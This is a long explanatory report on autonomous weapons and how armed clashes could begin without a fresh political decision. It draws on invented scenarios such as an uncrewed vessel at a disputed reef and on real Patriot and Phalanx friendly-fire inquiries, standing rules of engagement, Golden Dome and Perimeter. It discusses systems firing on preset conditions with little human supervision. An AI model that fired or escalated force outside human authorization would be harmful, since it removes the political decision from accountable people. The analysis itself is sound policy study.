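# Autonomous weapons and the decision to use force: how fighting could begin without a fresh political decision, and what legislatures can do

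## What does it mean for fighting to begin without a human decision?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The guns that warships use to shoot down incoming missiles can work this way, and landmines do so crudely. Most of the debate over such weapons is about their use in wars that have already started, including whether they can tell a soldier from a civilian and who is responsible when they kill the wrong person. A smaller body of work examines how they could cause fighting to begin. A state may place such a weapon opposite the forces of a country it is at peace with. If the weapon fires, people can die before any president, minister or parliament has considered whether to fight.

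The definition goes back to a US directive of November 2012, whose wording the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. The January 2023 edition is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), uses almost the same words. But in March the Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs the US Congress, still found no agreed definition in international use. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* reports that states settled the basic elements of one in September 2026.

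*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the American directive. CSIS wants the directive's definition to cover the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets, as well as the drone that delivers the explosive. Just Security, an online forum on national security law, sees no need for an overhaul and asks for tighter wording. The dispute matters for how fighting starts because it is harder to identify who activated a network than a gun.

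### Three decisions

When a machine opens fire, three separate decisions can be involved. The first is the decision to resort to force, which is a government's political decision to use armed force against another state or group. The second is activation, in which a person switches a system into a mode where it may fire by itself within set limits of place, time and target. The third is an engagement, a single use of the weapon against a single target or group of targets. In an ordinary war, they come in that order. An autonomous weapon that someone has activated can carry out an engagement even though nobody has decided to resort to force.

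Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, asked early on whether autonomous systems could take states into a conflict. Deeks (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Resort to Force*, saw this question in a scenario that a New York Times blog had used to open a discussion of weapons in ongoing wars. In the scenario, Estonian and Russian patrols, each with an armed robot, meet on a snowy border. A soldier trips and his rifle goes off. The Russian robot's software classifies the shots as an attack, and in less than a second both robots fire on the people in front of them.

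In another invented case, a navy keeps an armed, uncrewed vessel on patrol near a disputed reef. Two years ago the defence ministry approved its self-defence software. Last month a fleet commander ordered the patrol under the standing rules of engagement, the permanent orders that set out when units may use force without new permission. On Monday a lieutenant ashore set the vessel to fire back at any ship that shot at it within an area of sea ten miles across over the next 72 hours. On Tuesday night the radio link fails. A foreign coastguard cutter fires a burst ahead of the vessel, the sensors register gunfire, and the vessel shoots back and kills four people.

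People made many decisions in this story, but they made them before anyone knew there would be a cutter, and about "any ship that shoots" rather than this one. The last person to decide was a lieutenant, and constitutions do not give lieutenants the power to start a war. This arrangement is called pre-delegation: permission to use force if stated conditions arise, given in advance to a subordinate or built into a system.

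A crewed patrol boat might have done the same. Its captain also holds authority in advance, under what soldiers call unit self-defence, and may in some circumstances act on hostile intent before the other side has fired, so this kind of delegation is not new. But a captain on the spot can recognise a warning shot and hold fire even where the rules would let him shoot. In *Computer says, “war”*, the international security scholars Erskine and Miller (2026) summarise a scenario by Deeks in which autonomous underwater vehicles escalate towards war, partly because their software cannot decipher what a warning shot means. The scenario is a thought experiment, so it does not show how often this would happen, but it illustrates that an uncrewed vessel leaves nobody a last chance to decline to fire.

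The exchange at the reef is also not yet a war. Both governments can still apologise, pay compensation and pull back. But people died before either government could decide whether to start fighting, and the political decision left to them is whether to continue.

The ICRC holds that under international humanitarian law, the body of rules for conduct in war, a human always makes the decision to launch an autonomous weapon, and each attack begins when the weapon is activated, even if the strike comes much later. It reasons that only people can make the legal judgements the rules demand, and that with an autonomous weapon they can make them only beforehand. It concedes that views differ on when an "attack" begins. On the ICRC's account, the lieutenant attacked the cutter on Monday. This sensibly keeps a person responsible for the strike, but it explains poorly how hostilities began, since the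 lieutenant meant to protect a vessel for three days and had no authority to take the country into a conflict.

### Control before, during and after activation

If people decide before the weapon is activated, they also have to exercise control before then, through its design and the limits on its use. Engineers choose the target profile, a generalized description (such as a shape, a radar signature, or a speed and direction) that sensor readings must match before the weapon fires. Testers measure how often the match is wrong. A commander then sets the area, the duration and the permitted targets.

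The ICRC argues that users have a duty to judge in advance every strike the weapon could make, across the whole area and period of its use, because they do not choose which object will trigger a strike and probably will not know when or where it will come. This is feasible for a gun that fires only at missiles, for an hour, with its crew standing by, but it is hard to see how anyone could do it for a vessel that spends three months alone in contested water. The ICRC concludes that users can meet this duty only under strict constraints on the weapon and its surroundings.

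Control while the system is active means supervised operation, in which the system fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it. According to the ICRC, a human operator supervises almost all present systems in real time, many are fixed in place, and armed forces use most of them only where there are no civilians. Mines are the major exception. Supervision needs a working link and enough time to intervene, and some planners expect there to be too little time. Deeks (2024) notes in *Delegating war initiation to machines* that states may come to regard autonomy in initiating force as necessary against hypersonic missiles. Designers can also build in a hard stop, which makes the system cease fire or return to human control at a set threshold and needs neither a link nor an alert supervisor.

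American doctrine has moved in the same direction, at least on paper. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes a revision of the US military's targeting principles that the Pentagon approved in April but did not publish. A new chapter on the future foresees a shift from systems in which humans initiate actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and adds that the speed of war may require complete autonomy. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both statements can be true if the chapter describes the future and the official was describing the present. Because the document covers the choice of targets in battle rather than the decision to go to war, it is evidence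 about human supervision and only indirectly about how wars start.

After an engagement, people can recall the system, switch it off and find out what went wrong. *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (Erskine, 2025), a policy report for the Australian government, includes Deeks's advice that defence departments commit to open reviews of AI errors, modelled on existing reviews of civilian casualties. People can use such a review to correct the settings for the next patrol.

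Soldiers and journalists sum all this up in three phrases. A human is "in the loop" if he must approve each engagement, "on the loop" if he watches and can intervene, and "out of the loop" otherwise. Outlook India rightly warns that these are not agreed legal categories, and one weapon can fit more than one. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. A New York Times investigation, which Outlook India summarises, reported that people had directed the drone to the station and that software then picked the object to hit, probably propane tanks. The finding rests on recovered wreckage and the judgement of Ukrainian commanders and outside experts. Whether a human was "in the loop" depends on whether one considers the choice of the station or the choice of the object to hit.

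Official standards are similarly open-ended. According to The Cove, a professional site of the Australian Army, Britain asks for "appropriate human oversight" and NATO for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Neither phrase specifies when the human must act or what rank they must hold.

### Fixed rules and learned models

Control before activation is more useful when people can predict what the weapon will do, which depends on the kind of software it uses. With fixed rules, programmers specify when the weapon fires, for example when an object is heading towards the ship, faster than a set speed and within a set range. Anyone with access to the code can work out what the weapon will do for a given set of sensor readings. The ICRC points out that autonomous weapons need not use artificial intelligence, and many older ones do not.

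To build a learned model, engineers supply many examples, such as radar tracks or labelled images, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. No line of code defines a warship, so testers find out how the model behaves by trying it. This gives them error rates for conditions that resemble the tests, but little information about other conditions. Engineers can freeze the model before activation so that the deployed version is the one they tested. If it instead keeps adjusting itself at sea, it may behave differently when the weapon fires than it did when an officer approved its activation. The ICRC regards weapons whose effects a user cannot understand, predict or explain as indiscriminate by nature, and it is most concerned about machine learning that changes how a weapon functions after an attack has begun. It has a similar concern about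 swarms, because users can only estimate the probability of their collective behaviour.

A fixed rule can be unsafe even when a machine follows it correctly. The rule on the vessel at the reef was one line long, anyone could read it, and the vessel followed it. But a rule to "return fire" applies to a warning shot as well as to an attack. The people who wrote it either had not thought of that or saw no way to express the difference in terms a sensor can measure. A learned model might in principle be better at telling a warning shot from an attack, but nobody could say beforehand exactly where it would draw the line.

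### Advice to leaders and automated self-defence

Toni Erskine of the Australian National University led a research project from 2022 to 2025, funded by the Australian defence department, on how AI might enter decisions to go to war. She and Steven Miller of Harvard, who convened the project's workshops with her, distinguish two ways this could happen. In the first, a decision-support system gives human leaders a prediction or recommendation, such as that a neighbour will probably attack within the week, and the leaders make the final decision. The second is automated self-defence, in which a system both chooses a response to signs of aggression and carries it out. Erskine and Miller write that in certain settings this could in effect delegate the start of an armed conflict to a machine. Their examples are autonomous underwater or aerial vehicles that react to one another, and automated responses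 to cyberattacks.

What follows is about automated self-defence. AI advice also raises real problems, above all that people defer to what a computer tells them, but an office-holder still takes the decision, and a legislature can question that person. Erskine and Miller describe their project as a move from AI on the battlefield to AI in the war-room. That description fits advice better than it fits the vessel at the reef, where a decision that would otherwise be for the war-room is made at sea.

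In *AI and the Decision to Go to War* (2024), Erskine and Miller called a more direct role for AI in decisions to go to war inevitable and near. They cited the spread of AI through other kinds of decision and the pressure on states to match their rivals. These reasons make the development plausible but not inevitable, and in the later article they accept the word "speculative". Nuclear weapons are a partial counterexample. Erskine and Miller recount that France, Britain and the United States pledged in 2022 to keep human control over nuclear decisions, and that the American and Chinese presidents agreed on the same principle in November 2024. For conventional forces, they find that limits on AI in the decision to resort to force have rarely even been raised in negotiations.

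### Who is supposed to decide

Many democracies want a legislature involved before the state uses force because the whole population bears the deaths and taxes that a war brings, and its representatives can publicly demand the reasons for a war and refuse to approve it. Another reason is the fear that a small group deciding in private will make a mistake. In a text on the website of SafeGround, an Australian group, campaigners for a parliamentary vote on sending troops say it is too dangerous to leave the choice to a few people.

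The US Constitution divides war powers between Congress and the president. Congress declares war and raises and funds the armed forces. The president commands them and may repel a sudden attack without waiting for a vote. Congress last declared war in 1942. When it has approved the use of force since then, it has usually passed an authorization for use of military force (AUMF), a statute that permits the president to use force against stated adversaries or for stated purposes.

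Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973, over President Nixon's veto, to ensure that the "collective judgment" of both branches would apply when US forces enter hostilities. It requires the president to consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance". Where Congress has not declared war, the president must report to it within 48 hours of introducing forces into hostilities, or into a situation where circumstances clearly indicate that hostilities are imminent. The president must also report sending forces equipped for combat into foreign territory, airspace or waters, with exceptions for tasks such as supply and training.

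A second time limit, of 60 days, applies only to actual or imminent hostilities. It runs from the day the president submits the report or the day the report was due, whichever is earlier. The president must then end the use of force unless Congress has declared war, passed a specific authorization, extended the period by law, or cannot meet because of an armed attack on the United States. The president can take up to 30 more days by certifying in writing that the troops need the time to withdraw safely.

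Each of these duties assumes a moment when a president sends forces into or towards a fight. If the vessel at the reef were American, that moment would be hard to find, because the navy had sent it into calm water a month earlier and the first sign of hostilities was the burst from the cutter.

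## Which weapons already fire on preset conditions, and how have they failed?

Armed forces have for decades had weapons that can fire without a person's approval, used mainly to shoot down missiles. *Hands on the Trigger* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) names several, including Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on warships; Aegis, which directs a US warship's missiles against air attack; and Patriot, the US Army's ground-based air and missile defence. None of them has started a war. Patriot and Phalanx have killed at least seven people on their own side, and the official inquiries show how a weapon with preset conditions goes wrong.

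### From detection to firing

These systems follow roughly the same steps. A radar detects an object, and a computer joins successive detections into a track, a record of the object's position, speed and direction. The computer classifies the track by comparing it with stored criteria, such as those for a ballistic missile. Patriot and Aegis can also send a coded radio query, called identification friend or foe (IFF), which equipment on a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. Operators set rules beforehand about which classes of object the system may engage. If a track satisfies those rules, the next step depends on the firing mode.

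In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if a person authorizes the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless a person stops it, so a distracted or undecided operator lets the shot go ahead. The crew can also abort a missile in flight. Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of such systems, gives this account in *Patriot Wars*. He complains that the automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement once it is under way.

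Designers added automatic modes because people react slowly. According to *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, the modes on Aegis and Patriot are for raids large enough to overwhelm the operators, and crews can quickly return both systems to human control. The Los Angeles Times' *Shielding U.S. Warships* described layered ship defences, from missiles that engage aircraft at 40 to 60 miles to Phalanx, the last resort, at one mile. A missile flying just below the speed of sound takes more than four minutes to arrive from 50 miles away, though radar may not detect it that far out. It covers the last mile in about five seconds. On land, MIT OpenCourseWare slides (2004) give total flight times of three to four minutes for one of the Iraqi missiles that Patriot crews had to consider, and six to seven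 for another.

The US Army did not at first want Patriot to run automatically. According to Hawley, the engineers took its automatic logic from Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles that was briefly in service in the 1970s. Once someone authorised Safeguard to engage, the computer largely ran the battle, which was tolerable in a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among ordinary aircraft, and the early guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode. They switched it on against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 because there was too little time to do anything else. Hawley says the army became complacent after that war, reduced its crews' training and experience, and kept relying on the automatic mode.

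### Patriot in 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the air force's board of inquiry. Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, and the Patriot crew's screen showed it coming straight at them. The criteria for that class covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were so broad that an aircraft starting its descent met them.

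Other protections were missing that night. The Tornado's IFF did not respond, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit did not display. All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted set of IFF codes, but the battery did not have them loaded. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew contacted headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and had only a limited view of the air traffic.

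The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. The board thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The Tornado's IFF (identification friend or foe) system was faulty, but the settings were most at fault, because Patriot's computer applied its criteria as written and the crew complied with their rules. The crew did decide to launch, but this human decision gave little protection because their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and they had very little information from anywhere else.

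Commanders responded by putting the launchers on standby. Batteries could stay in automatic mode, but nothing would fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. In April a Patriot radar reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, which Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare the launchers, and had either forgotten or never known that his batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared the place where the missile should have been, its seeker found a US Navy F-18, and the pilot died.

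In this case the machine first reported a target that was not there. The settings then turned an order to prepare into an order to fire. An army board blamed the operator and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, since he could have aborted the missile after launch. Hawley calls that hindsight, and he has a point, because the new safeguard depended on one man remembering, under pressure, which mode other people's equipment was in.

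In a third incident, the crew of an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that they mistook for an enemy one. According to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, the battery had been tracking the aircraft by mistake. This is the only one of these accidents in which a person responded to a system's error with force.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US secretary of defense, nonetheless judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, eight of them successfully and the ninth probably so. With the two friendly aircraft included, 18 percent of the 11 engagements were mistakes, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. The board attributed the mistakes partly to the number of coalition flights. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties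 during the campaign, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile, so even a very small chance of error per aircraft could produce a tragedy. The board also criticised the IFF equipment, which had performed badly in exercises for years, and a largely automatic way of operating that suited heavy missile attacks better than skies full of friendly aircraft.

The board wanted operators to have more control. The US Air Force went further and withdrew Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved each shot. Hawley observes that a ballistic missile often arrives before approval can be given, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, no more missiles came. The episode shows that case-by-case approval removes most of the danger to friendly aircraft but also much of the defence.

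The evidence on whether better supervision can prevent these failures is discouraging. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an army briefing which admitted that 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had let other skills decline, including those needed to keep track of friendly aircraft. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that the general in charge of air defence artillery worried about "unwarranted trust in automation". Hawley doubts that training can fully solve the problem, because people are bad at watching a machine for hours and then intervening correctly within a minute. He warned the army about this in a 1992 paper, so he is defending his own forecast, but the British inquiry separately reached similar conclusions about trust and training.

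### Phalanx accidents

Phalanx has less time to react than Patriot and usually fires without a second check. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the Phalanx gun on the frigate USS Jarrett was in automatic mode when it fired at chaff, the material that ships release to confuse a missile's radar. About four rounds hit the battleship USS Missouri, which had released the chaff, but there were no casualties.

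Accounts of this incident differ. The U.S. Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents* attributes it to a malfunction during a real Iraqi missile attack. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places it later that afternoon, during a false alarm. The crew of a British destroyer had seen smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up, and warned the other ships that a missile was probably coming. If the second account is right, "malfunction" may be the wrong word, because the gun was set to fire at threatening radar echoes and chaff is meant to produce misleading ones.

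The deadliest of these accidents happened in an exercise off Taiwan on 17 September 1994. A civilian Learjet was towing a target for the frigate Cheng Kung, whose Phalanx gun was supposed to fire only after the jet had flown past. The gun fired 3.9 seconds too early and killed all four people on the jet. Investigators found a series of human errors. The captain had ordered the automatic setting because he feared firing too late, and had posted no lookout to watch the jet. An officer then mistook a radio reply for clearance. The crew had not used the remote control panel, so the captain had no button within reach to stop the gun. Taiwan's Control Yuan, a state watchdog, also found that a technician from the manufacturer had increased the gun's radar detection range that day at the navy's request. Both the operators and the settings were at fault, and there is no finding that the gun departed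 from its settings.

On 4 June 1996 the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6E attack aircraft that was towing a target for it in the Pacific. Both airmen ejected and survived. According to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*, a fault in the ship's Phalanx gun was first suspected, but the crew had mistakenly locked the gun on to the aircraft instead of the target.

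Several of these failures can accurately be blamed on human error, but that label can hide why the error was easy to make. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces some military accidents to the way armed forces buy software. If operators can comment only during final testing, it is too late to change the basic design, and they end up with confusing displays and hidden weaknesses. Americans for Responsible Innovation also treats brittleness and opacity as design problems. This explanation fits the F-18 case well. It fits the Taiwanese case less well, because leaving out the lookout would have been unwise with any design.

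CNAS defends automation by arguing that people misidentify targets too. It suggests that better automated data processing might have prevented the crew of the cruiser Vincennes from shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. That is plausible, but it is a stronger argument for giving crews better information than for removing the need for their approval.

### Why these accidents did not start wars

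Automatic defences usually target munitions. Destroying a munition kills nobody, and the state that launched it has already used force. These defences also fire close to the ship or base they protect, so foreigners who keep their distance are fairly safe. Crews have mostly used the automatic modes in exercises or in wars already under way, where one more shot did not change whether two states were at peace.

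In each fatal accident the weapon hit an aircraft with people in it, so the type of target no longer offered protection against escalation. The remaining protection was that the victims were allies. Britain and the United States shared evidence about the Tornado, and President Clinton accepted a Japanese apology the day after the Yugiri accident. A rival government would have less reason to believe that it was an accident, and might not get access to the wreckage or the crew. These cases show that allies can resolve such mistakes peacefully, but none of them involved adversaries in peacetime.

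In peacetime, a larger share of alarms would also be false. Over Iraq there was about one enemy missile for every 4,000 friendly sorties. Around a disputed reef, ships and aircraft pass every day but there may be no real attack for years, so a weapon with the same error rate per object would be wrong nearly every time it fired.

### Loitering munitions and uncrewed vessels

A loitering munition flies over an area and looks for a target that matches its stored descriptions. Unlike Phalanx, it may search far from anything it is defending, and its targets, such as radars and armoured vehicles, usually have crews. CNAS describes an American example, LOCAAS, which could fly 70 miles out, search 62 square miles and destroy a missile launcher. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing grew too much as the search became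 wider or longer. A data link would have let a person confirm the target, but it would have added cost and a new point of weakness.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* takes a more favourable view of such weapons, arguing that telling military equipment from civilian objects is often a simple matter of object recognition and that the mistakes are fairly predictable. An anti-tank weapon might attack heavy construction vehicles, but using it near them could still be lawful if the military gain outweighed the risk to civilians and no more discriminate weapon was available. This is reasonable in a war between two armies, where an enemy tank is a lawful target wherever it stands. In peacetime, correctly recognising a foreign tank or warship does not justify firing on it. The decision then depends on what its crew are doing, and a shape or radar signature reveals little about that.

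For now, the main protection with loitering munitions is that armed forces usually launch them after fighting has begun. An armed uncrewed vessel on patrol lacks even that protection. It operates in peacetime, among ships with people on board, and it carries the thing it defends into contested water, so "close to the defended asset" can mean close to another country's coast. The American CAPTOR mine of 1979 was much more limited, according to CNAS. It sat on the deep sea floor, ignored surface ships, released a torpedo only at submarines that sounded hostile, and was intended to attack in the event of war.

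Like such a vessel, the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado had poor communications and had to rely on its own sensors and on rules set elsewhere. But the battery's crew could have waited before firing, whereas an uncrewed vessel without a link will wait only if its software is programmed to.

### Golden Dome and interceptors in space

Golden Dome is a planned missile shield for the United States that President Trump ordered in January 2025. The order's requirements include interceptors in orbit that can hit a missile in its boost phase, while its engines are still burning. In May 2025 Trump put the cost at $175 billion and promised the system by the end of his term. Late that year the Space Force began awarding contracts for prototype interceptors.

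The engines of an intercontinental missile burn for roughly three to five minutes. Satellites need part of that time to detect the launch and work out the missile's course, and the interceptor needs part of it to reach the missile, so whoever approves the shot may have well under a minute or two to decide. The presidential order lists the threats the shield must defeat but does not specify who would approve a shot. Pentagon policy calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force. CNAS interprets this policy as not requiring a person to approve or watch every engagement.

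A space-based interceptor would still aim at a rocket, as Patriot does, but the other old protections would be weaker. It would strike near the launching country, thousands of miles from the cities it defends, when the rocket's final destination may be unclear. It might also have to strike in peacetime, when a launch is far more likely to be a test or a satellite than an attack. Leaders could keep the automatic mode off until a crisis, as the army first intended with Patriot, but then a surprise attack might get through. If they left it on, they would have decided in advance to destroy another state's rocket based on how the system classified it. Safeguard's designers faced a simpler choice because they were planning for a nuclear war that had already begun.

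### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to retaliate with nuclear weapons if an attack killed its leaders or cut them off. Western writers often call it the Dead Hand. Its central part is a command rocket that would fly over the country and transmit firing orders to the remaining nuclear missiles. The Soviet military tested the system in 1984 and put it on duty soon afterwards. In 2011 Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, said in an interview that it still existed and was on combat duty.

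Perimeter is a Soviet-built system for nuclear retaliation, and accounts differ on how much of the launch decision it leaves to people. According to Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet officer who had worked on it, the leadership first had to switch the system on in a crisis. Sensors then had to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and contact with the high command had to be lost. If all this happened, authority passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker, who decided whether to launch the command rockets. The American journalist David Hoffman, who drew on Yarynich, reported that Soviet planners had considered a version without those officers and rejected it. Other accounts describe a system that could act by itself. Russia has not published the design, and the system's present state is uncertain.

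By Yarynich's account, Perimeter is a form of pre-delegation in which people act at the first and last steps, and it would continue a war rather than begin one, unless its sensors were wrong. Silence from headquarters is also one condition for passing launch authority down the chain of command. A patrol vessel that keeps its permission to fire after its radio link fails operates under a milder form of the same rule.

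## What may commanders do under standing rules without asking?

The captain of an American warship does not need permission from Washington to shoot at someone who attacks the ship or is about to. The authority comes from the Standing Rules of Engagement, which are issued by the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, and approved by the secretary of defense. The current text is Chairman's instruction 3121.01B of June 2005. Parts of it are secret, but the Department of Defense (2023) released a redacted copy after a freedom-of-information request. Just Security dates the first edition to 1994 and the latest to 2005, and *Hegseth's 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026) still treats the 2005 text as the basic reference. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) links Defense Secretary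 Pete Hegseth's March 2026 complaint about "stupid rules of engagement" to a wider weakening of legal safeguards in the armed forces.

The rules cover everything US forces do outside US territory, in peace as well as war, so they apply even to a vessel on routine patrol. *Rules of Engagement*, a chapter in a handbook for US Army lawyers, explains that they convey national policy to commanders who may be unable to reach headquarters. They are also supposed to keep US forces from provoking unwanted escalation.

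### Who may authorize what

| Authority | What it covers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Individual self-defence | The service member and other US forces nearby | The service member, unless the unit commander limits it |
| Unit self-defence | The unit and other US forces nearby | The unit commander |
| National self-defence | The United States, its forces and, in some circumstances, its citizens, their property and US commercial assets | Unit commanders, within limits in a classified appendix |
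| Collective self-defence | Foreign forces or people whom the US has designated | Only the president or the secretary of defense |
| Declaring a force hostile | Every member of that force, whatever he or she is doing | Authorities named in the same classified appendix |

Unit self-defence is both a right and an obligation, and under the instruction commanders "always retain" it. There have been exceptions in practice. In 2003, for example, the US Air Force ordered Patriot units to get its approval even to defend themselves.

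A commander may use force in self-defence against a hostile act or hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or people and property it has designated. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force against any of these. Both definitions also cover force, or the threat of it, that would hinder the forces' mission. People at any level may judge whether force is imminent, using the facts they have at the time, and imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". A lieutenant could therefore follow the rules and still open fire on a foreign ship that has not fired and might not fire for some time.

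When there is time, forces should warn the other side and let it withdraw, although the army handbook says they do not have to. Their response may be heavier than the attack, but no heavier than a decisive response requires. They may also pursue an attacker who continues to threaten them. Once the United States has declared a force hostile, US troops can attack its members simply for belonging to it, without first warning them or waiting for them to pose a threat.

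The rules are designed to be permissive. Commanders may use any lawful weapon they have unless a superior has restricted it or reserved it for higher approval. This seems to include autonomous weapons that the Pentagon has approved and fielded, though much of the detail about reserved weapons and tactics is classified.

### Hold, tight and free

In air defence, commanders also set a weapons control status, which determines how sure crews must be of a target's identity before they fire. *Machines Under Command*, an opinion article in The American Mind, defines three statuses. Under weapons hold, crews fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. Under weapons tight, they fire only at targets they have positively identified as hostile. Under weapons free, they may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly. Commanders change the status as the threat changes, and different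 units can have different statuses at the same time.

The article proposes the same system for autonomous weapons, with tight or free for a declared conflict zone at sea that has little civilian traffic, and hold for a crowded city. One advantage is that a specific person sets the status and can answer for it. But the proposal does not work well in peacetime. The article treats hold as requiring a person to authorize each engagement, yet its own definition lets a unit on hold fire in self-defence. A gun crew on hold can judge whether it is under attack, but an uncrewed vessel with self-defence software could fire without anyone's approval. Hold is also the status a navy would naturally choose for a peacetime patrol. To restrain such a vessel, commanders would need a further setting that switches off the self-defence software.

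### The Stark and the Vincennes

A crew may die if it waits too long to defend itself, or kill people who meant no harm if it fires too early. The US Navy made both mistakes in the Persian Gulf within fourteen months during the Iran-Iraq War.

On 17 May 1987, the crew of the frigate USS Stark tracked an approaching Iraqi jet. Iraq was not an enemy of the United States, and American crews were used to its aircraft flying past on their way to attack Iranian shipping. The crew radioed the pilot to ask who he was, but he fired two Exocet missiles. Both hit, killing 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx gun, which might have stopped the missiles, was on standby. Iraq apologised and called the attack a mistake. The navy's investigation found that the existing rules had already allowed the captain to defend the ship before it was hit. Commanders in the Gulf then received clarified rules, which stressed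 that they did not have to wait to be shot at.

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when an aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military and civilian planes shared. The Vincennes's crew took it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. They radioed warnings, got no answer, and came to believe it was descending towards them. About seven minutes after take-off, the captain fired two missiles. The aircraft was Iran Air Flight 655, and all 290 people on board died. The navy's investigators found that the ship's Aegis system had recorded the aircraft climbing.

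The Stark's captain treated an approach as routine because nearly all such approaches had been routine. The Vincennes's captain was in the middle of a gunfight and expected an attack. If a navy requires less evidence before firing, its ships are less likely to miss a real attack, as happened on the Stark, but more likely to shoot down a civilian aircraft, as the Vincennes did, unless the evidence itself gets better.

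Software that compared successive altitudes would not have reported the airliner's climb as a descent, but it might not have avoided another of the crew's errors. They had picked up a military identification code, probably from a different aircraft at the airport, and attributed it to the airliner. A program that received the same code would also have treated it as evidence.

### Hostile intent in Afghanistan

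Soldiers in Afghanistan routinely made such a choice, which ships' crews seldom face. Erica Gaston's *When Looks Could Kill* (2017) draws on more than 75 interviews with soldiers, military lawyers and observers to compare how American, British, French and German forces used self-defence there.

She reports that soldiers killed civilians who came too close to convoys, ran away during night raids, or dug irrigation ditches that looked to the soldiers like holes for bombs. A British journalist saw American soldiers shoot a man who was crossing a river with a yellow plastic can. People carried water in such cans, but insurgents also made bombs with them. The man had no weapon or bomb parts. In other cases soldiers fired on a speeding car and then learned that the driver was taking a pregnant woman to hospital. An American commander said of such cases that the soldier had followed the rules and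 the Afghans had done nothing wrong.

Experienced officers disagreed about what counted as a hostile act or hostile intent. A former senior US commander said a woman who shone a light on soldiers breaking into her home at night was showing hostile intent. A French commander described a shepherd who was clearly reporting a convoy's position by phone. He called this a hostile act but would not have ordered anyone to shoot the man.

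Gaston's interviews show how soldiers reasoned but not how often they were wrong, so she cites US military studies for the scale of the problem. The Center for Army Lessons Learned found that the vast majority of civilian casualties in Afghanistan occurred in self-defence situations, and a Defense Department study ranked mistaken perceptions of hostile intent among the leading causes. Gaston also found that forces learned from experience and stopped making some of the broadest judgements. Investigators had trouble holding anyone to account, partly because they deferred to what the soldier said he had perceived.

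American forces can invoke self-defence wherever they or their partners are present, and they have used it to justify significant strikes in Syria and Somalia. Gaston warns that this can lower the threshold for resorting to force. People ordered those strikes, but by relying on their authority to protect a unit, they ended up fighting beyond the established battlefield.

### Defending the unit and defending the nation

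Gary Corn (2016), in *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?*, argues that the rules are wrong to derive every kind of self-defence, down to a single soldier's, from the law on when a state may use force. Corn was a US Army lawyer who had served as deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. By his account, the rules began as guidance for naval forces in the Cold War, and at sea this approach makes some sense, because an attack on a warship takes so much force that one can reasonably assume it is aimed at the nation. But a platoon that drives bandits away from a food-distribution point is not defending the United States in that sense.

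Corn sees two bad results. As the United States claimed a broader right to act before an attack, the authority of small units and individuals also broadened, without a proper legal basis. And because the rules borrow the phrase "inherent right" from the UN Charter, many soldiers came to believe they had a natural right to defend themselves that no commander could limit.

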